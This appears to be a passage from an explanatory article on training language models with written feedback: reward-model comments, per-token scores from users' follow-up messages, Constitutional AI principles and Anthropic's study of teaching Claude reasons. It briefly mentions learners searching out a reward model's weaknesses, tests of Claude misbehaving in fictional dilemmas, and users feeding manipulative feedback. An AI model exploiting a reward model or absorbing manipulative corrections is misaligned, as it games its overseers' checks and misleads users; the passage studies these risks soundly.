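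Putting the comments into the reward model's instructions was less effective than training on them. With a scoring guide based on the expert's assessments, each learner achieved about 35 per cent of the improvement. For Haiku, this was no better than an untrained reward model with the expert's ordinary instructions.

These results are compatible with *HelpSteer2-Preference*. RewardBench tests a reward model on fixed pairs, while Ye and Benton tested whether one stays useful as a learner searches for its weaknesses. Reasons might help a reward model withstand that search even if they don't improve its RewardBench score. Ye and Benton's expert was also a single AI model, so its comments were probably more uniform than those of many people typing freely.

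Using an AI expert hides the method's main drawback, which is how much time it would take a human. The smallest version with Qwen used 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more in each later round. If a human editor took 15 minutes over each story, the first 3,000 alone would take 750 hours. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two training runs for each method.

### Learning from a user's next message

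People often comment on chatbots' responses without being asked. A user who wanted a one-word answer and got a sentence may write "I said YES or NO only". In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turn such messages into a score for every token of the response.

The program shows the model the conversation again, this time with the user's next message added as a hint. It doesn't ask for a new response, but calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of the old one. The score for token $y_i$ is

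$$A_i=\log_2\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, and $y_{<i}$ are the earlier tokens of the response. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely. This works like on-policy distillation, except that the model with the hint takes the place of a stronger model.

The scores come from the model's own interpretation of the message, so they add nothing new about the user. If the next message is unrelated to the response, for example when someone asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the scores are close to zero and the model barely changes.

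Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, selected because they seemed to contain feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chatbot responses, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7 per cent but slightly lowered the model's score on hard maths and coding problems. A smaller Qwen model's win rate rose from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, and it also got slightly worse at maths and coding. Training it to copy the responses in the conversations cut its win rate to 18.9 per cent, partly because older and weaker models had written them.

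The method can also adapt to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker, because the same AI model played the user and judged the results. Real users may also complain less clearly, or leave without giving any feedback.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) is less encouraging. Training on feedback in users' messages improved scores on MTBench but not on a harder test. When a strong model rewrote a poor response using the user's complaint, the result was not necessarily better than when it answered the request from scratch. The complaint may often have pointed out something the strong model would have got right anyway.

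Users write their messages anyway, so learning from them is worthwhile even if each one teaches the model little. But some users want misleading or unsafe answers, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

A model can also learn to make better use of comments. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers a question, receives written feedback and answers again, and the program rewards both answers. Because there may be nobody to write feedback after training, in one version the model also critiques its own first answer, and the program rewards the answer that follows from the critique.

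### Principles that one person writes once

Unlike a comment or correction, which applies to one attempt, a written principle can apply to all of them. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles in ordinary language. A language model then uses the list to revise responses and to judge which of two responses is better, and another model trains on the results.

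Conveying a one-sentence style rule through comparisons could take almost two hours. Writing a page of such rules takes far less time than conveying them all through comparisons, although deciding which rules to include may not be as quick.

The model can apply the page to a million pairs of responses, but its judgements add no information about the author's wishes and may add mistakes. If it misreads a principle, the error affects every pair the principle applies to, whereas a person's slip affects only one. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that AI-written judgements can introduce a bias that training then reinforces.

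Anthropic's experiments suggest that explaining the reasons for good behaviour can help a model extend that behaviour to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Claude, the company's AI model, to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Claude then almost never misbehaved in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas of its own. It also helped to train Claude on documents about its constitution, which sets out how it should act and why, and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

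That kind of success is not yet typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model may be able to explain a principle but still apply it only in situations like those in its training.

### Reading words as the trainer meant them

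A sentence can convey many bits only if the learner interprets it the way the trainer intended. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water". Standing still obeys the instruction, but a trainer who wanted that would have told the robot to stand still.

Their formula captures this reasoning. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want it to walk around the water or to stay put, and that they could have said either "don't go into the water" or "stay put". Read literally, "don't go into the water" fits both wishes, so it doesn't help the robot choose between them. But suppose the behaviour the person wants is worth one point, the other is worth nothing, and β is 5. Under the formula, a person who wants the robot to walk around the water will say "don't go into the water" 92 per cent of the time, while a person who wants it to stay put will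 say it 8 per cent of the time. A robot that hears this sentence can therefore be 92 per cent sure that it should walk around the water.

This works only if the robot is right about what else the person might have said. A visitor who doesn't know that the robot understands "stay put" might say "don't go into the water" when they want it to stand still. Principles have the same problem, because people write them with familiar situations in mind. Jeon and colleagues treat a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the training environment, so the learner remains unsure what the designer would want in a new one. A learner could treat a written principle the same way.

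Taking every comment at face value is also risky because some comments are wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately. A user who insists that a correct answer is wrong would then teach the model an error more efficiently than with a thumbs-down.

Simple comparisons can help catch misreadings. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to four readings of "put fragile things on top": glass only, anything thin, anything expensive, or anything that has broken before. Identifying the one the owner meant takes 2 bits, or at least six comparisons at 0.36 bits each. The comparisons have to include items on which the four readings differ, such as a cheap plastic cup that has cracked before.
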